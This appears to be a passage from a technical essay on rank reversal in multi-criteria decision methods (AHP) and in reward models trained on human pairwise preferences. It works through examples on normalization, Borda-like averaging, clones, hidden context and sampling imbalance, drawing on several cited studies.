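Critics of AHP see rank reversal as a symptom of a deeper problem, which is that users set the weights of the criteria without regard to the options being compared. Dyer (1990), in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, calls AHP's rankings arbitrary for this reason. A weight of one third for depth has no meaning until someone specifies what it is a third of. Wedley and Wijnmalen (2004), in *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals*, point out that dividing by the sum makes the whole set of options the unit. Adding an option changes the unit, so the old weights no longer express the same trade-off.

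Schoner illustrates this with houses whose true values a computer knows. House A's location is worth 20, its size 5 and its condition 5. The same criteria are worth 4, 10 and 1 for house B, and 20, 2 and 8 for house C. The totals are 30, 15 and 30. Location matters four times as much as size for house A, but size matters 2.5 times as much as location for house B, so neither criterion is more important in general. If a user gave the three criteria equal weights and divided each value by the sum for its criterion, C would score 0.38 and A 0.37, although both are worth 30.

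One repair is to set each criterion's weight in proportion to the options' total value on it. With houses A and B, the weights are 24, 15 and 6 out of 45, and the houses score 30/45 and 15/45. Adding C changes the weights to 44, 17 and 14 out of 75, and the scores to 30/75, 15/75 and 30/75. A is worth twice as much as B in both cases.

Wedley and Wijnmalen apply the same idea when nobody knows the true values. They multiply each weight by the factor by which its column's sum grows. In the vaccine example, adding D multiplies the sum for depth by 20/11, the sum for concision by 12/11 and the sum for accuracy by 27/18. Multiplying the equal weights by these factors and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives about 0.41, 0.25 and 0.34. B then scores 0.32 and A scores 0.31, and their ratio is 1.04, as it was before D was added.

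Adjusting the weights keeps the original trade-off but does not establish that it was right. Belton and Gear themselves asked for adjusted weights in 1985, and Peng and colleagues found that the outcome depends on which option the user starts with. In their example, the values of A on three criteria are 0.20, 0.35 and 0.30, and those of B are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10. If the user declares the criteria equally important when only A is present, B ends up ahead by 67 to 63. If the user does so when only B is present, A ends up ahead by 28 to 18. This is better evidence for the critics' own point that "equally important" is a different claim about A's levels of quality than about B's, though Peng and colleagues take it as proof that the method fails.

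Normalizing the weights can also reverse a ranking while the set of options stays the same. Wedley and Wijnmalen discuss an example in which two groups of criteria have weights of 0.55 and 0.45, and the larger group contains a criterion on which both options tie. The second option leads by 0.523 to 0.477, but deleting the tied criterion puts the first ahead by 0.51 to 0.49. This happens because the deleted criterion carried 60 per cent of its group's weight, which passed to the group's other two criteria. A developer with a grouped rubric could cause such a reversal by dropping an aspect on which all the responses scored the same. Rescaling all the remaining weights by one common factor avoids the reversal. Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, recommend keeping the criterion and giving every option a zero on it.

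Raw totals with fixed weights give stable rankings, but they also depend on a choice of trade-off. Kang and Stam, in *PAHAP*, quote Dyer's warning that rankings from fixed rating scales can be arbitrary even though they "will not change when new alternatives are added or deleted". Adding up ratings for depth and concision assumes that a point on one is worth a point on the other. A developer can defend or reject that assumption, but nobody chooses the trade-off when normalization makes it shift with every sampled response.

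### Multiplying, or comparing two at a time

Barzilai and Golany (1994), in *AHP rank reversal, normalization and aggregation rules*, avoid the problem by discarding normalized weights. They keep the ratios between options and combine the criteria with a weighted geometric mean:

$$\frac{V_A}{V_B}=\prod_c\left(\frac{a_c}{b_c}\right)^{v_c}.$$

A divisor applied to both options cancels, and the other options do not appear in the formula. In the vaccine example, A's ratings multiply to 72 and B's to 81, so B's score is $(81/72)^{1/3}$, or 1.04, times A's, with or without D. Kazibudzki reports that Barzilai and Golany also showed that no normalization can prevent rank reversal. That result presumably concerns AHP's setting, in which judges state only ratios and any divisor has to come from the options, so it would not rule out dividing ratings by the top of a fixed scale.

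Multiplying ratings instead of adding them changes what counts as a good option. Ishizaka and Siraj give the example of a person who likes apples and pears equally. Multiplication ranks a bag of 5 apples and 4 pears (20) above a bag of 15 apples and 1 pear (15), although the second bag holds almost twice as much fruit. Similarly, a response with ratings of 2 and 3 beats one with 5 and 1, by 6 to 5, although its total is lower. A developer may want this for some aspects, since good style should perhaps not make up for a false answer, but wanting to avoid rank reversal is no reason to adopt this judgment about quality.

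Multiplication also requires a meaningful zero, which rating scales usually lack. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings of 5, 5 and 2 multiply to 50 and rank above ratings of 4, 4 and 3, which multiply to 48. If the developer relabels the scale as 0 to 4, the products become 16 and 18 and the order reverses. Adding the ratings would give the same order on both scales, because every response would lose 3 points.

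Saaty raises two further, weaker objections to the multiplicative method. The first is that a score of 0.2 becomes 0.45 when raised to a weight of 0.5 but 0.62 when raised to a weight of 0.3, so the more important criterion seems to contribute less. But a smaller factor lowers the product more, as a poor score on an important criterion should. The second objection is that multiplication gives wrong results where the right answer is known. Three options that bring in 1 and 3, 2 and 4, and 3 and 5 dollars have shares of 0.222, 0.333 and 0.444 of the total. Saaty reports 0.207, 0.369 and 0.425 for the multiplicative method, but gives the first option a score of 1 where the stated formula yields 1.44. A weighted geometric mean with Saaty's weights of 1/3 and 2/3 gives 0.220, 0.335 and 0.445. The objection is correct in principle, since dollars should be added, but the error in this example is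 small.

Kang and Stam instead normalize within each pair. On each criterion, they divide an option's value by the sum of the two options' values, and then take the weighted average across criteria. For A against B in the vaccine example, A's shares are 0.1 for depth, 0.9 for concision and 0.47 for accuracy. The weighted average is 0.49, so B wins narrowly, and adding a third response can't change that. Kang and Stam then derive an overall ranking from these averages and show that it has no reversals under fairly mild conditions on consistency.

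A developer who needs only pairwise labels could stop after the first step, but the labels might then contradict each other. Suppose response A has ratings of 9, 3 and 1, B has 3, 1 and 9, and C has 1, 9 and 3. Against B, A's shares are 0.75, 0.75 and 0.1, which average 0.53, so A wins. By the same arithmetic, B beats C and C beats A, although all three have a raw total of 13. Normalizing within pairs makes each label independent of other responses, but there may be no single list of scores that would produce all the labels.

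### The case for letting the order change

Saaty and Vargas replied to Belton and Gear in 1984 that rank reversal can be legitimate. They distinguished absolute measurement, in which a judge rates each option on its own against a standard in memory, from relative measurement, in which a judge compares the options with each other. In relative measurement, an option's worth depends on how many others there are and how good they are. Saaty notes in *Rank from Comparisons and from Ratings in the Analytic Hierarchy/Network Processes* that even a poor option can earn a high weight on a criterion if its rivals are poorer still. On this view, a method that always preserves rank ignores a real effect of the other options on an option's worth.

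The best-known example comes from Corbin and Marley (1974). A woman in a small town finds two hats in the only hat shop and slightly prefers one. Then the clerk brings out another copy of her preferred hat, and she buys the less preferred one because she does not want to meet someone wearing the same hat. Saaty adds that she would not change her mind if the shop sold computers. Her judgments about the two products could be identical in both cases, so the decision maker has to say whether the number of copies matters. Saaty also argues that the number of copies cannot be an ordinary criterion, because it is not a property of any one option.

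A factory example fits the mathematics better. Saaty imagines a plant with three divisions of equal capacity, 100,000 tons in total, and reuses Belton and Gear's proportions for the products A, B and C. The plant makes about 45,100 tons of A and 47,000 of B. If it adds a product D with the same proportions as B and keeps the old ratios within each division, output of A falls to about 36,500 tons and output of B to about 28,900, which reverses their order. Dividing by the sum is correct here because the products share a fixed capacity, so making more of one leaves less for the others.

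Saaty and colleagues do not recommend the distributive mode for everything. Ishizaka and Siraj summarize the guidance that Saaty and other AHP researchers have published:

- If nobody will add or remove options, use the distributive mode.
- If options may come and go, and their worth should depend on what else is available, use the distributive mode.
- If options may come and go, and the others should not affect the outcome, use the ideal mode.

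Saaty's rule is stricter for options that judges rate one at a time. The judge must treat these options as independent, and adding another should never change their order. Saaty mentions decisions about university admissions, hospital patients and military promotions, where fairness is a reason to preserve rank.

### The critics' answer

Schoner accepts that a new option can rightly change a ranking if it brings information. Zalkind (2008), in *Justified and Unjustified Rank Reversal in Decision Aid Methodologies*, quotes the standard example, from Luce and Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957). A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant orders salmon because the steak might be bad. The waiter mentions that the kitchen also has snails and frog's legs. The diner detests both but switches to steak, because usually only good restaurants serve them. Schoner suggests testing whether the new ranking lasts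 after the added option is removed. The diner would not switch back on learning that the frog's legs had run out, because they mattered only as information about the restaurant. A reversal caused by normalization fails the test because it disappears when the user removes the added option.

Under Zalkind's own, similar criterion, a reversal is unjustified if it still occurs after the decision maker has had the chance to reconsider every judgment and has changed none of them.

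Schoner replies to the hat example that if scarcity matters, it should be a criterion. Saaty's own calculation, in *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory*, does treat it as one, giving style a weight of 0.4 and rareness 0.6. The preferred hat is three times as good on style and the two are equally rare, so the preferred hat leads by 0.6 to 0.4. When the copy appears, Saaty changes the judgment on rareness so that the other hat counts as six times as rare. The other hat then wins by about 0.51 to 0.25. If the judgment on rareness had stayed the same, the preferred hat would still have led, by about 0.37 to 0.26. The reversal therefore comes from the changed judgment, not from normalization alone. The example supports a person's right to change their mind, which the critics never disputed.

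In Schoner's counterexample about summer sports, someone who rates tennis above golf overall discovers hiking and gives it the same ratings as tennis for enjoyment and health benefits. AHP may now rank golf first, even though the person prefers both tennis and hiking to golf. Hiking is not a copy of tennis in any ordinary sense, so a rule against copies would be hard to justify.

Part of the disagreement comes from mixing up two tasks. Saaty cites an example in which a company prefers Jack to Susan because he has computer skills it needs, although she is better at everything else. After the company hires John, who also has those skills, Susan becomes more valuable than Jack. Kang and Stam describe two applicants for one job who have equally good computer skills, and observe that their similarity should not make each half as attractive. Both examples are convincing. Existing members matter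 when deciding who adds most to a team, as in Saaty's example, but not when picking one person, as in Kang and Stam's. *Games and Decisions* and the critics mostly discuss the second task. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* takes a similar middle position, that rank reversal does not invalidate the method but users need to identify the situations that suit it.

### Whether the defence covers a reward model

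None of these writers was discussing reward models, so applying their arguments to one is an inference. The inference is fairly small, because a reward model computes its score $r(x, y)$ from a prompt $x$ and a single response $y$, with no input for the other responses that a rater or a script saw. It cannot score the short answer about vaccines above the long one when there are two copies of the long one, and below it when there is only one. In Saaty's terms, it performs absolute measurement, for which Saaty himself insists that rank must not change.

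Labels that depend on the set therefore reach the model as contradictions. Suppose that the developer samples responses to the vaccine prompt many times, and that half the sets contain A, B and C while the other half also contain the copy of B. Each set without the copy yields one label in which B beats A. Each set with the copy yields two in which A beats B, since the copy has the same text. A therefore wins two thirds of the comparisons. If the network fits that rate exactly, the Bradley-Terry model puts A ahead by $\log 2$, or 0.69. Had the copy appeared in fewer than a third of the sets, B would have come out ahead. The sign of the gap would depend on how often the language model repeated itself, and neither ranking would reflect a change in what the rater thinks of A or B. (Copies can also affect a reward model when nobody normalizes anything, through the way it combines comparisons.)

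The factory example does not support the defence, because responses do not draw on a fixed supply of accuracy or depth. The hat example is closer to an application that shows a user several answers at once. There, a second copy of a good answer adds little, and a different answer may be more useful even if it is slightly worse. But that is a reason to score the whole set of answers, or to give the model the other answers as input, whereas a standard reward model scores each answer separately.

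A new response can also give the rater information, as the frog's legs did. For example, it may reveal an error in an earlier response. Saaty argues that even ratings given one at a time depend indirectly on other options, because people form their idea of an excellent answer from the answers they have seen. In both cases, the rater should be able to revise the ratings. The revisions can then change the order because of something about the responses themselves, so the change remains valid when the model later scores one of them alone. Dividing the ratings by their sum or maximum is no substitute for revision, because it adjusts them in the same way whether or not the rater has learned anything from the new response.

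The defence therefore fails for the usual kind of reward model, and the critics' case applies to any script that normalizes aspect ratings within a set of responses before adding them up. How much this matters in practice depends on whether developers write such scripts. Those who do can remove this cause of reversal by replacing each set's sum, maximum or spread with fixed numbers, which requires no new judgments from the raters.

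## The view that the reward model reverses rankings without any normalization

Fixed divisors stop a third response from changing the label for the other two. But the reward model still has to merge all the labels into one score per response, and when raters disagree, merging them can by itself reverse a ranking.

### Five raters and a near copy

Suppose five raters score two responses to the same prompt, A and B, from 1 to 5, judging each response on its own. Three raters give A a 5 and B a 4, and the other two give A a 1 and B a 5. A script compares each rater's two scores and produces three labels favoring A and two favoring B. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these labels scores A higher than B by $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41.

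The developer then adds C, a near copy of B that every rater scores one point lower.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from each of three raters | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Rating from each of two raters | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Mean rating | 3.4 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Wins without C | 3 | 2 | |
| Wins with C | 6 | 7 | 2 |

B beats C on all five labels, but A beats C on only three. B now has more wins than A, and a new fit puts B ahead by 0.30, even though three of the five raters still prefer A to B. No rater has changed a rating, each rater's labels are consistent, and the script has not normalized anything.

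The new fit gets every pair wrong by about 18 percentage points. It predicts that A beats B 42 per cent of the time and beats C 78 per cent of the time, but the true rate is 60 per cent for both. It also predicts that B beats C 82 per cent of the time, when B always does. No set of three scores can reproduce all three rates. However, the predicted rates add up to the same totals as the actual rates, 120 per cent for A and 140 per cent for B.

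### Scores and average win rates

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the order of the fitted scores follows such totals in general. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater was or which aspect the rater was judging. Let $p(x,y)$ be the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers $x$ to $y$, with a tie counting as one half. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each response any score. A regularization penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_x r(x)^2$ in the loss keeps the scores finite. Under these conditions, the model ranks each response $x$ by its average win rate, which is the average of $p(x,y)$ over the other responses $y$. The Borda count, a voting rule in which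 each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it, produces the same ranking.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, give an equation that makes the result easy to derive. At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero. For each response $x$ in a set of $m$, this means

$$\frac1m\sum_{y} p(x,y) \;=\; \frac{\lambda}{m}\,r(x) + \frac1m\sum_{y}\sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big).$$

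The left side is the average win rate in the data, and the last term is the average win rate that the model predicts. Both sums include $x$ against itself, which counts as one half. (Procaccia and colleagues print $\lambda$ where the summed loss gives $\lambda/m$, but the order is the same.)

Now replace $r(x)$ on the right with a variable $t$:

$$h(t)=\frac{\lambda}{m}\,t+\frac1m\sum_{y}\sigma\big(t-r(y)\big).$$

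The sum runs over the whole set, so $h$ is the same function for every response, and it rises with $t$. Each response's average win rate equals $h$ evaluated at its score, so a higher win rate always goes with a higher score. The argument also holds without a penalty if a finite minimum exists. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 review by An and Du, treats the link to the Borda count as established.

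Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that a response's average win rate equals its average percentile. For each rater, the percentile is the share of the set that the rater scores lower than the response, counting ties and the response itself as half. Adding C to the set raises B's percentile from 25 to 50 for the first three raters, who score C below B, and from 75 to 83 for the other two. A's percentile rises from 75 to 83 for the first three and falls from 25 to 17 for the other two. A's average percentile therefore rises from 55 to 57, and B's rises from 45 to 63.

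Training on pairs orders responses the same way as converting each rater's scores to percentiles and averaging them. This is an implicit normalization that depends on the set of responses being rated. Like z-scoring, it preserves each rater's order but can change the order of the averages across raters.

Raters can also exploit the dependence on third responses, a known weakness of the Borda count. If the three raters who prefer A gave B a 2 instead of a 4, C would beat B by three labels to two. A would then have six wins, C five and B four. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

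### Predicting the ratings instead

A developer who has the ratings can train a model to predict them directly by least-squares regression. If the model can give each response any score, the best score is the response's mean rating, which does not depend on the other responses. In the example, regression gives B 4.4 and A 3.4 with or without C.

Here the reversal brings the Bradley-Terry order into line with the means, but a reversal can also make the two disagree. In a counterexample by Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60 per cent of people value A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. For B, 90 per cent value it at 3 and the rest at 1, while everyone values C at 2. The mean values of A, B and C are 6, 2.8 and 2. The majority preference matches the order of the means on every pair, since A beats both B and C 60 per cent of the time and B beats C 90 per cent of the time. But when all three are compared,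 the average win rates are 0.57 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.33 for C, so the Bradley-Terry model ranks B first, whereas it would rank A first without C.

Whether the mean is the better target depends on what the ratings measure. Averaging counts a point equally for every rater and everywhere on the scale, so two raters who strongly dislike A can outweigh three who slightly prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. Pairwise training would teach the chatbot to mention the grant less, even though the information matters greatly to the minority who need it. The researchers add that giving the most weight to people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

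The two methods agree under a condition on the raters' deviations from the mean. If $u(x,z)$ is the value of response $x$ in hidden context $z$ and $\bar u(x)$ is its mean, the deviation is

$$\varepsilon(x)=u(x,z)-\bar u(x).$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that both methods produce the same order if the deviations are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each one. The proof also requires that small differences between deviations can occur, which rules out some unusual distributions. The five raters' deviations are not independent, since each rater deviates from the mean by the same amount on C as on B. They also follow different distributions, since the scores for A range from 1 to 5 but those for B only from 4 to 5. A developer who kept the ratings could check for such differences in spread before choosing a method.

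No algorithm can always recover the order of the means from the labels alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two populations that produce identical labels, and their proof also works on a five-point scale. Suppose everyone gives A a 3. In one population, half the raters give B a 5 and half give it a 2, for a mean of 3.5. In the other, half give B a 4 and half give it a 1, for a mean of 2.5. Half the labels favor B in both populations, so an algorithm given only the labels must return the same order for both and is wrong about at least one.

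Procaccia and colleagues prove a stronger version, in which the error in the estimated mean rewards can be arbitrarily large even with two types of rater and two responses. Their construction puts no limit on how highly one type can value a response. Ratings from 1 to 5 do limit the error, but the responses can still be ranked in the wrong order, as in the example above.

### Clones

The Belton-Gear copy reversed a ranking by changing the divisors, but a copy can also reverse the ranking of a reward model trained on ordinary comparisons, which use no divisors. Procaccia and colleagues show this with three types of rater. Forty per cent prefer A to B to C, 30 per cent prefer C to A to B, and 30 per cent prefer B to C to A. For each rater, a response has one tenth the Bradley-Terry strength of the response ranked just above it. Across all raters, A beats B 64 per cent of the time, B beats C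 64 per cent of the time, and C beats A 55 per cent of the time.

Adding up each response's win rates, with one half for the response against itself, gives A 1.59, B 1.50 and C 1.41. An exact copy of C adds 0.64 to B's total but only 0.45 to A's, so B overtakes A by 2.14 to 2.04. The majority preferences form a cycle, so which response should come first is debatable, but a second copy of C provides no information about that.

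Procaccia and colleagues tested this with text, using the prompt "Describe Paris". The language model GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions focused on food, art or romance, and also simulated the raters. Forty per cent of the raters liked romance best and art second, 30 per cent liked food best and romance second, and 30 per cent liked art best and food second. This is the same cycle, with romance as A, art as B and food as C. For each comparison, the researchers drew two topics at random, had the model write a new description for each, and asked a randomly chosen type of rater to pick one. A second dataset added a fourth topic, "restaurants", which is nearly a clone of food. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons.

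The reward model was a small neural network that read an embedding of each description (a list of numbers representing the description's meaning). The standard fit, averaged over 20 training runs, gave romance the highest reward on the first dataset and art the highest on the second. The topics' expected win rates predict this result. If every simulated rater followed its type without error, then in the first dataset romance would win 55 per cent of its comparisons with other topics and art would win 50 per cent. In the second, romance would win 50 per cent and art 57 per cent.

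The study shows that the reversal can happen when each text appears in only one comparison, as in many real datasets. It does not measure how often this happens, because the researchers chose preferences that form a cycle and told the model to write on separate topics. They note that ordinary answers to the prompt might be more balanced.

Their remedy is to give less weight to responses that resemble others in the set. The weight $w(x)$ is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to $x$ than to any other response in the set. The loss becomes

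$$-\sum_{x,y} w(x)\,w(y)\,p(x,y)\,\log\sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_x w(x)\,r(x)^2,$$

and its minimum ranks responses by a weighted average win rate, $\sum_y w(y)\,p(x,y)$. For example, let the space be a square with responses at three of its corners, which have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a new response appears right beside one of the corners with a weight of 0.375, the two share about 0.42 between them, and the other weights hardly change. In the Paris study, the weighted fit put romance first on both datasets.

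Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted scores barely change when the added response is close enough to an existing one. The proof assumes that raters value similar responses similarly and choose between near copies almost at random. Labels computed from ratings can violate the second assumption, because a response rated 4 always beats one rated 3, however similar the two are.

In the five-rater example, B still leads when A has half the weight and B and C have a quarter each, with a weighted win rate of 0.575 to A's 0.55. B overtakes A because it wins all five comparisons with C, its near copy, and weighting by similarity only partly offsets this. If the raters had scored B and C equally, A would have stayed ahead even without weights, by 6 wins to 4.5.

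### Choosing from more than two responses

So far, "independence of irrelevant alternatives" has meant that the order of two options does not depend on the others. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses a definition from choice theory, which requires the ratio between two options' chances of being chosen to stay the same whatever else is on offer. The Bradley-Terry model and its extension to larger sets satisfy this definition because the ratio is always $p_i/p_j$. However, the ranking that the model learns from disagreeing raters can still depend on a third response, as in the example of the five raters.

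Xu and colleagues argue that preferences over text do not satisfy the choice-theory definition, because many texts are nearly equivalent. Suppose people are equally likely to prefer dogs or cats, and a chatbot guesses their favorite pet. If the options are "dog", "cat" and "feline", half of them should still choose "dog", but a model that gives all three options the same score predicts that only a third will.

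A reward model can reverse a ranking when raters pick the best of three or more responses. Suppose 60 per cent of raters like $y_1$ and $y_2$ equally and dislike $y_3$, and 40 per cent like only $y_3$. Shown all three, the raters choose them 30, 30 and 40 per cent of the time. The model matches these shares by scoring $y_3$ higher than the others by $\log(4/3)$, or 0.29, even though most raters prefer both $y_1$ and $y_2$ to $y_3$. If raters saw only $y_2$ and $y_3$, 60 per cent would choose $y_2$, and the model would correctly score it higher by $\log(3/2)$, or 0.41.

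The same thing happened with a real language model. Xu and colleagues collected answers to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" from GPT-3.5, which tended to be concise, and GPT-4, which gave more information. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, with instructions to favor informative answers 70 per cent of the time and concise ones otherwise. The two training sets had 800 queries each. The first had one answer per query from each model, and the second had one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. Reward models built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2 picked the preferred answer in about 70 per cent of test pairs after training on the first set, but in fewer than half after training on the second. In the second set, GPT-4's three answers split 70 per cent of the choices, or about 23 per cent each, while the single GPT-3.5 answer got 30 per cent.

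For standard reward models, this failure does not arise when raters compare two responses at a time. Xu and colleagues suggest splitting larger queries into pairs, though they caution that this may have flaws of its own. One flaw appears in the example with three responses if a script records only that the chosen response beat each of the others. $y_1$ then beats $y_3$ in 30 per cent of queries and loses to it in 40 per cent, so $y_3$ still ranks first. If raters rate all three responses and the script compares every pair, $y_1$ beats $y_3$ by 60 to 40, which avoids the problem. The problem would return if the script kept only the pairs that include the top-rated response.

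### Unequal numbers of comparisons

The average-win-rate theorem also assumes that every pair is equally likely to enter the data. If $n_{xy}$ is the number of comparisons between $x$ and $y$, the condition at the minimum becomes

$$\lambda\,r(x)=\sum_{y\ne x} n_{xy}\Big[p(x,y)-\sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big)\Big].$$

The right side now depends on which responses $x$ was compared with and how often, so the function $h$ is no longer the same for every response and the proof fails.

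With the five raters, the winner depends on how often the script samples each pair. Suppose it uses the comparison between A and B $k$ times as often as each of the other two comparisons. Without a penalty, A and B tie at $k=2$, B leads if $k$ is smaller, and A leads if $k$ is larger. A developer could therefore change the top response without changing any ratings.

Unequal sampling can reverse even one consistent rater. Suppose a rater gives A a 5, B a 4 and five other responses a 2. The script compares A with B once and B with each of the others once, but never compares A with the others. The training file has six labels, all of which agree with the ratings. With a penalty weight of 1 on the summed loss, the fit minimizes

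$$-\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)-\sum_{j=1}^{5}\log\sigma(r_B-r_j)+\tfrac12\sum_x r(x)^2.$$

At the minimum, B scores about 0.76, A about 0.55 and the others about −0.26. B ranks above A, although A won their only comparison. Each score at the minimum equals the total contribution from the response's wins minus the total from its losses. A's one win adds 0.55. B's five wins add a total of 1.32, and its loss to A subtracts 0.55.

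This is consistent with the proof that a model which fits all of one rater's labels reproduces that rater's order, because the penalty here prevents the model from fitting them all. If the penalty weight falls below about 0.5, A moves ahead, and at 0.1 it leads 2.6 to 1.6. Comparing all 21 pairs would also put A ahead. A would then have six wins and B five, so by the average-win-rate theorem A would lead at any penalty weight.

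### A neural network that sees each pair once

In a real dataset, a response often appears in only one comparison. A model with a separate score for each response could then learn only which responses had won. A neural network can learn more because its shared parameters in effect pool the results of similar responses. Its score for one kind of response therefore depends on how often that kind beat the opponents the developer happened to sample. The theorem does not cover this case exactly, but the Paris study suggests that the theorem's prediction can also hold for kinds of responses.

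Developers usually stop training after one pass over the data, which can act like a penalty because the scores have little time to move apart. If the model with separate scores is trained on the six labels, starting from equal scores, each win in the first small step raises a score by half the step size and each loss lowers it by the same amount, so B rises by 2 step sizes and A by only 0.5. With enough further training, A would overtake B. For the same reason, a network whose training stops early could overrate a kind of response that is mostly compared with weak ones. How much this matters depends on the network and its training, which the calculation leaves out.

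A network can also avoid merging conflicting labels if the text reveals the hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues saw this in a public Anthropic dataset in which raters had judged helpfulness in one part and harmlessness in the other. The prompts in the two parts differed so much that they revealed which standard applied. The researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite standard, which removed this clue.

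They then tested the models on pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52 per cent of the prompts, compared with 4 per cent for a model trained only on harmlessness and 25 per cent for a model trained on both. The ranking of the same two answers can therefore depend on how training combines helpfulness and harmlessness, though this was not a test of the average-win-rate formula itself.

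To remedy this, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that output a range of possible scores for each response, and ranked responses by the low end of the range. This penalizes responses on which the standards disagree. The better of two versions cut the rate of harmful choices from 32 to 13 per cent without changing accuracy on helpfulness.

Sharing parameters across responses can also cause reversals. When a model can give each response any score and every pair is equally common, it never reverses a unanimous preference. If every rater prefers $x$ to $y$, then $x$ also beats every third response at least as often as $y$ does, so $x$ has a higher average win rate. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this guarantee, known as Pareto optimality, fails for linear reward models, which compute the score as a weighted sum of fixed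 features. A linear model can also miss a ranking that a majority supports on every pair, even when the model can represent that ranking and all pairs are equally common.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the reversal with a single rater and a limit on the size of the feature weights. Suppose the rater's true weights on two features are 0.5 and 1. Response $a$ has features (1, 0), $b$ has (0, 0) and $c$ has (−0.1, 0.1), so their true values are 0.5, 0 and 0.05. If the model's weights must have a length of 1, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest near (1.00, 0.06). These weights score $c$ at −0.09, below $b$, because putting $a$ far ahead of both reduces the loss more than ranking $b$ and $c$ correctly. With several raters, disagreement can limit the weights in much the same way, without any explicit rule.

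A more flexible model does not necessarily prevent reversals. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that polynomials of any fixed degree can still reverse unanimous preferences, as can networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, under suitable limits on their parameters. The proofs show that some dataset produces a reversal for each such model, which is little evidence of how a large network behaves when trained on typical data.

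Researchers have proposed changing either the algorithm or the data. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm for linear models that produced fewer violations of both requirements than the Bradley-Terry fit. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual kind of loss and change which pairs the model is trained on. They prove that, under further assumptions, a linear model preserves unanimous preferences if the feature differences between paired responses have equal length and point in all directions equally often. Even then, the model can contradict a consistent majority ranking.

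## Which conversions can change the order

When the near copy C put B ahead of A, the fit to the labels caused the reversal. The script that writes the labels can also determine the order. One rater's scores always give the same labels, but when a script merges several raters, the labels can depend on whether it compares differences, ratios or only order, and on whether it compares before or after averaging. Two scripts that differ in these ways can produce opposite labels from the same ratings.

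### Five ways to fill the matrix

Gleich and Lim list five ways to build one pairwise matrix from many raters' scores. Here $R_{\alpha i}$ is the score that rater $\alpha$ gives response $i$. Among raters who scored both $i$ and $j$, $P_>$, $P_<$ and $P_=$ are the shares who scored $i$ higher than, lower than and the same as $j$. A positive entry means $i$ is preferred to $j$.

| Construction | Entry for $i$ against $j$ | What leaves it unchanged |
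|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | mean of $R_{\alpha i}-R_{\alpha j}$ | Adding a constant to a rater's scores |
| Log ratio | mean of $\log R_{\alpha i}-\log R_{\alpha j}$ | Multiplying a rater's scores by a positive constant |
| Sign | $P_>-P_<$ | Any increasing relabelling of a rater's scores |
| Sign without ties | $\dfrac{P_>-P_<}{P_>+P_<}$ | Any increasing relabelling of a rater's scores |
| Log odds | $\log\dfrac{P_>+P_=}{P_<+P_=}$ | Any increasing relabelling of a rater's scores |

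Only the last three constructions give a pairwise matrix that stays the same under every monotone transformation of the ratings, although Gleich and Lim also write this about their pairwise matrix in general. They list the first construction as invariant to translation and the second as invariant to scale, which are much weaker properties.

The three constructions based on signs always rank two responses in the same order, since each is positive exactly when more raters prefer $i$ to $j$ than $j$ to $i$. They differ in the size of the entry, which matters when fitting scores to three or more responses. The log odds are infinite if every rater prefers the same response.

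### Nine ratings, three rankings

Suppose three raters score three responses from 1 to 5.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3.67 | 2.92 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

When every rater has scored every response, the mean difference between two responses is the difference between their means, and the mean log ratio compares their geometric means. Differences therefore rank the responses C, A, B, while ratios rank them C, B, A, because A's single 1 lowers its geometric mean more than its arithmetic mean. A beats each of the others by two raters to one, and C beats B unanimously, so the majority sign ranks them A, C, B.

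Differences and signs rank A above B, but ratios rank B above A. If the developer labels the same scale 2 to 6, A's ratings become 6, 6 and 2, and B's become 4, 4 and 4. The products are then 72 and 64, so ratios also favor A. Adding just a quarter of a point to every rating would also reverse the order given by ratios. As the added constant grows, that order approaches the one given by differences. A developer who uses ratios therefore gets an order that can depend on the number at which the scale starts.

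A ranks above C when ratings are converted to signs, but below C when they are converted to differences or ratios. The order under differences also reverses if the ratings 1 to 5 are relabelled as 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16, which gives A an average of 10.7 and C an average of 9. This relabelling cannot change any single rater's labels. Gleich and Lim's general claim is false for this example.

A script that writes one label per rater would produce two labels for A over C and one for C over A. A script that averages first would produce one label, for C over A. If A and C were the only responses, a Bradley-Terry model would put A ahead by $\log 2$ after the first script and C ahead after the second. (With B included and every pair compared equally often, the first script leaves A and C level, at four wins each.)

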